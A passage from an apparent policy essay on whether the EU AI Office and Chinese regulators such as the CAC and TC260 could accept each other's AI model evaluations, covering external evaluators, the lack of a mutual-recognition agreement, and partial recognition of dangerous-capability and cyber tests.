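The EU could act without waiting for either government. The AI Office can already ask any Chinese provider on the European market for its test reports, whoever carried out the tests. The EU Code's criteria for external evaluators are expertise and protection of confidential information, not nationality, so a signatory could in principle hire a Chinese one. The AI Office invited Concordia AI to join its workshop on evaluators, which suggests that it is open to the idea. Sceptics will answer that a Chinese organisation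 can't refuse its own government. That is a serious objection to sharing unpublished weaknesses or model weights, but a much weaker one to using a published report whose tests European experts can repeat.

### Why there is little for the law to recognise

Legal recognition usually begins with two approvals that serve roughly the same purpose. The EU has agreements with several countries under which each side accepts certain product tests from the other's laboratories. Under the AI Act, foreign bodies may similarly assess high-risk AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but China has no such agreement for AI.

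Better relations alone would not be enough for the blocs to recognise each other's approvals of general-purpose models. Neither the EU nor the OECD issues an approval that the CAC could accept. The AI Office could not treat a Chinese filing as proof that a model is safe from misuse by terrorists, because the provider may never have tested for that. Nor could it endorse a filing procedure that penalises accurate answers about Chinese history.

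The authorities could still come to recognize parts of each other's procedures. If TC260 added tests for dangerous capabilities to the national standard, and European experts found them sound, the AI Office could announce that it will accept the results as part of a model report. The CAC could likewise accept a European laboratory's cyber tests and handle the questions about politics itself. Each authority would still make its own decision on the model, but the company would pay for the expensive tests only once.
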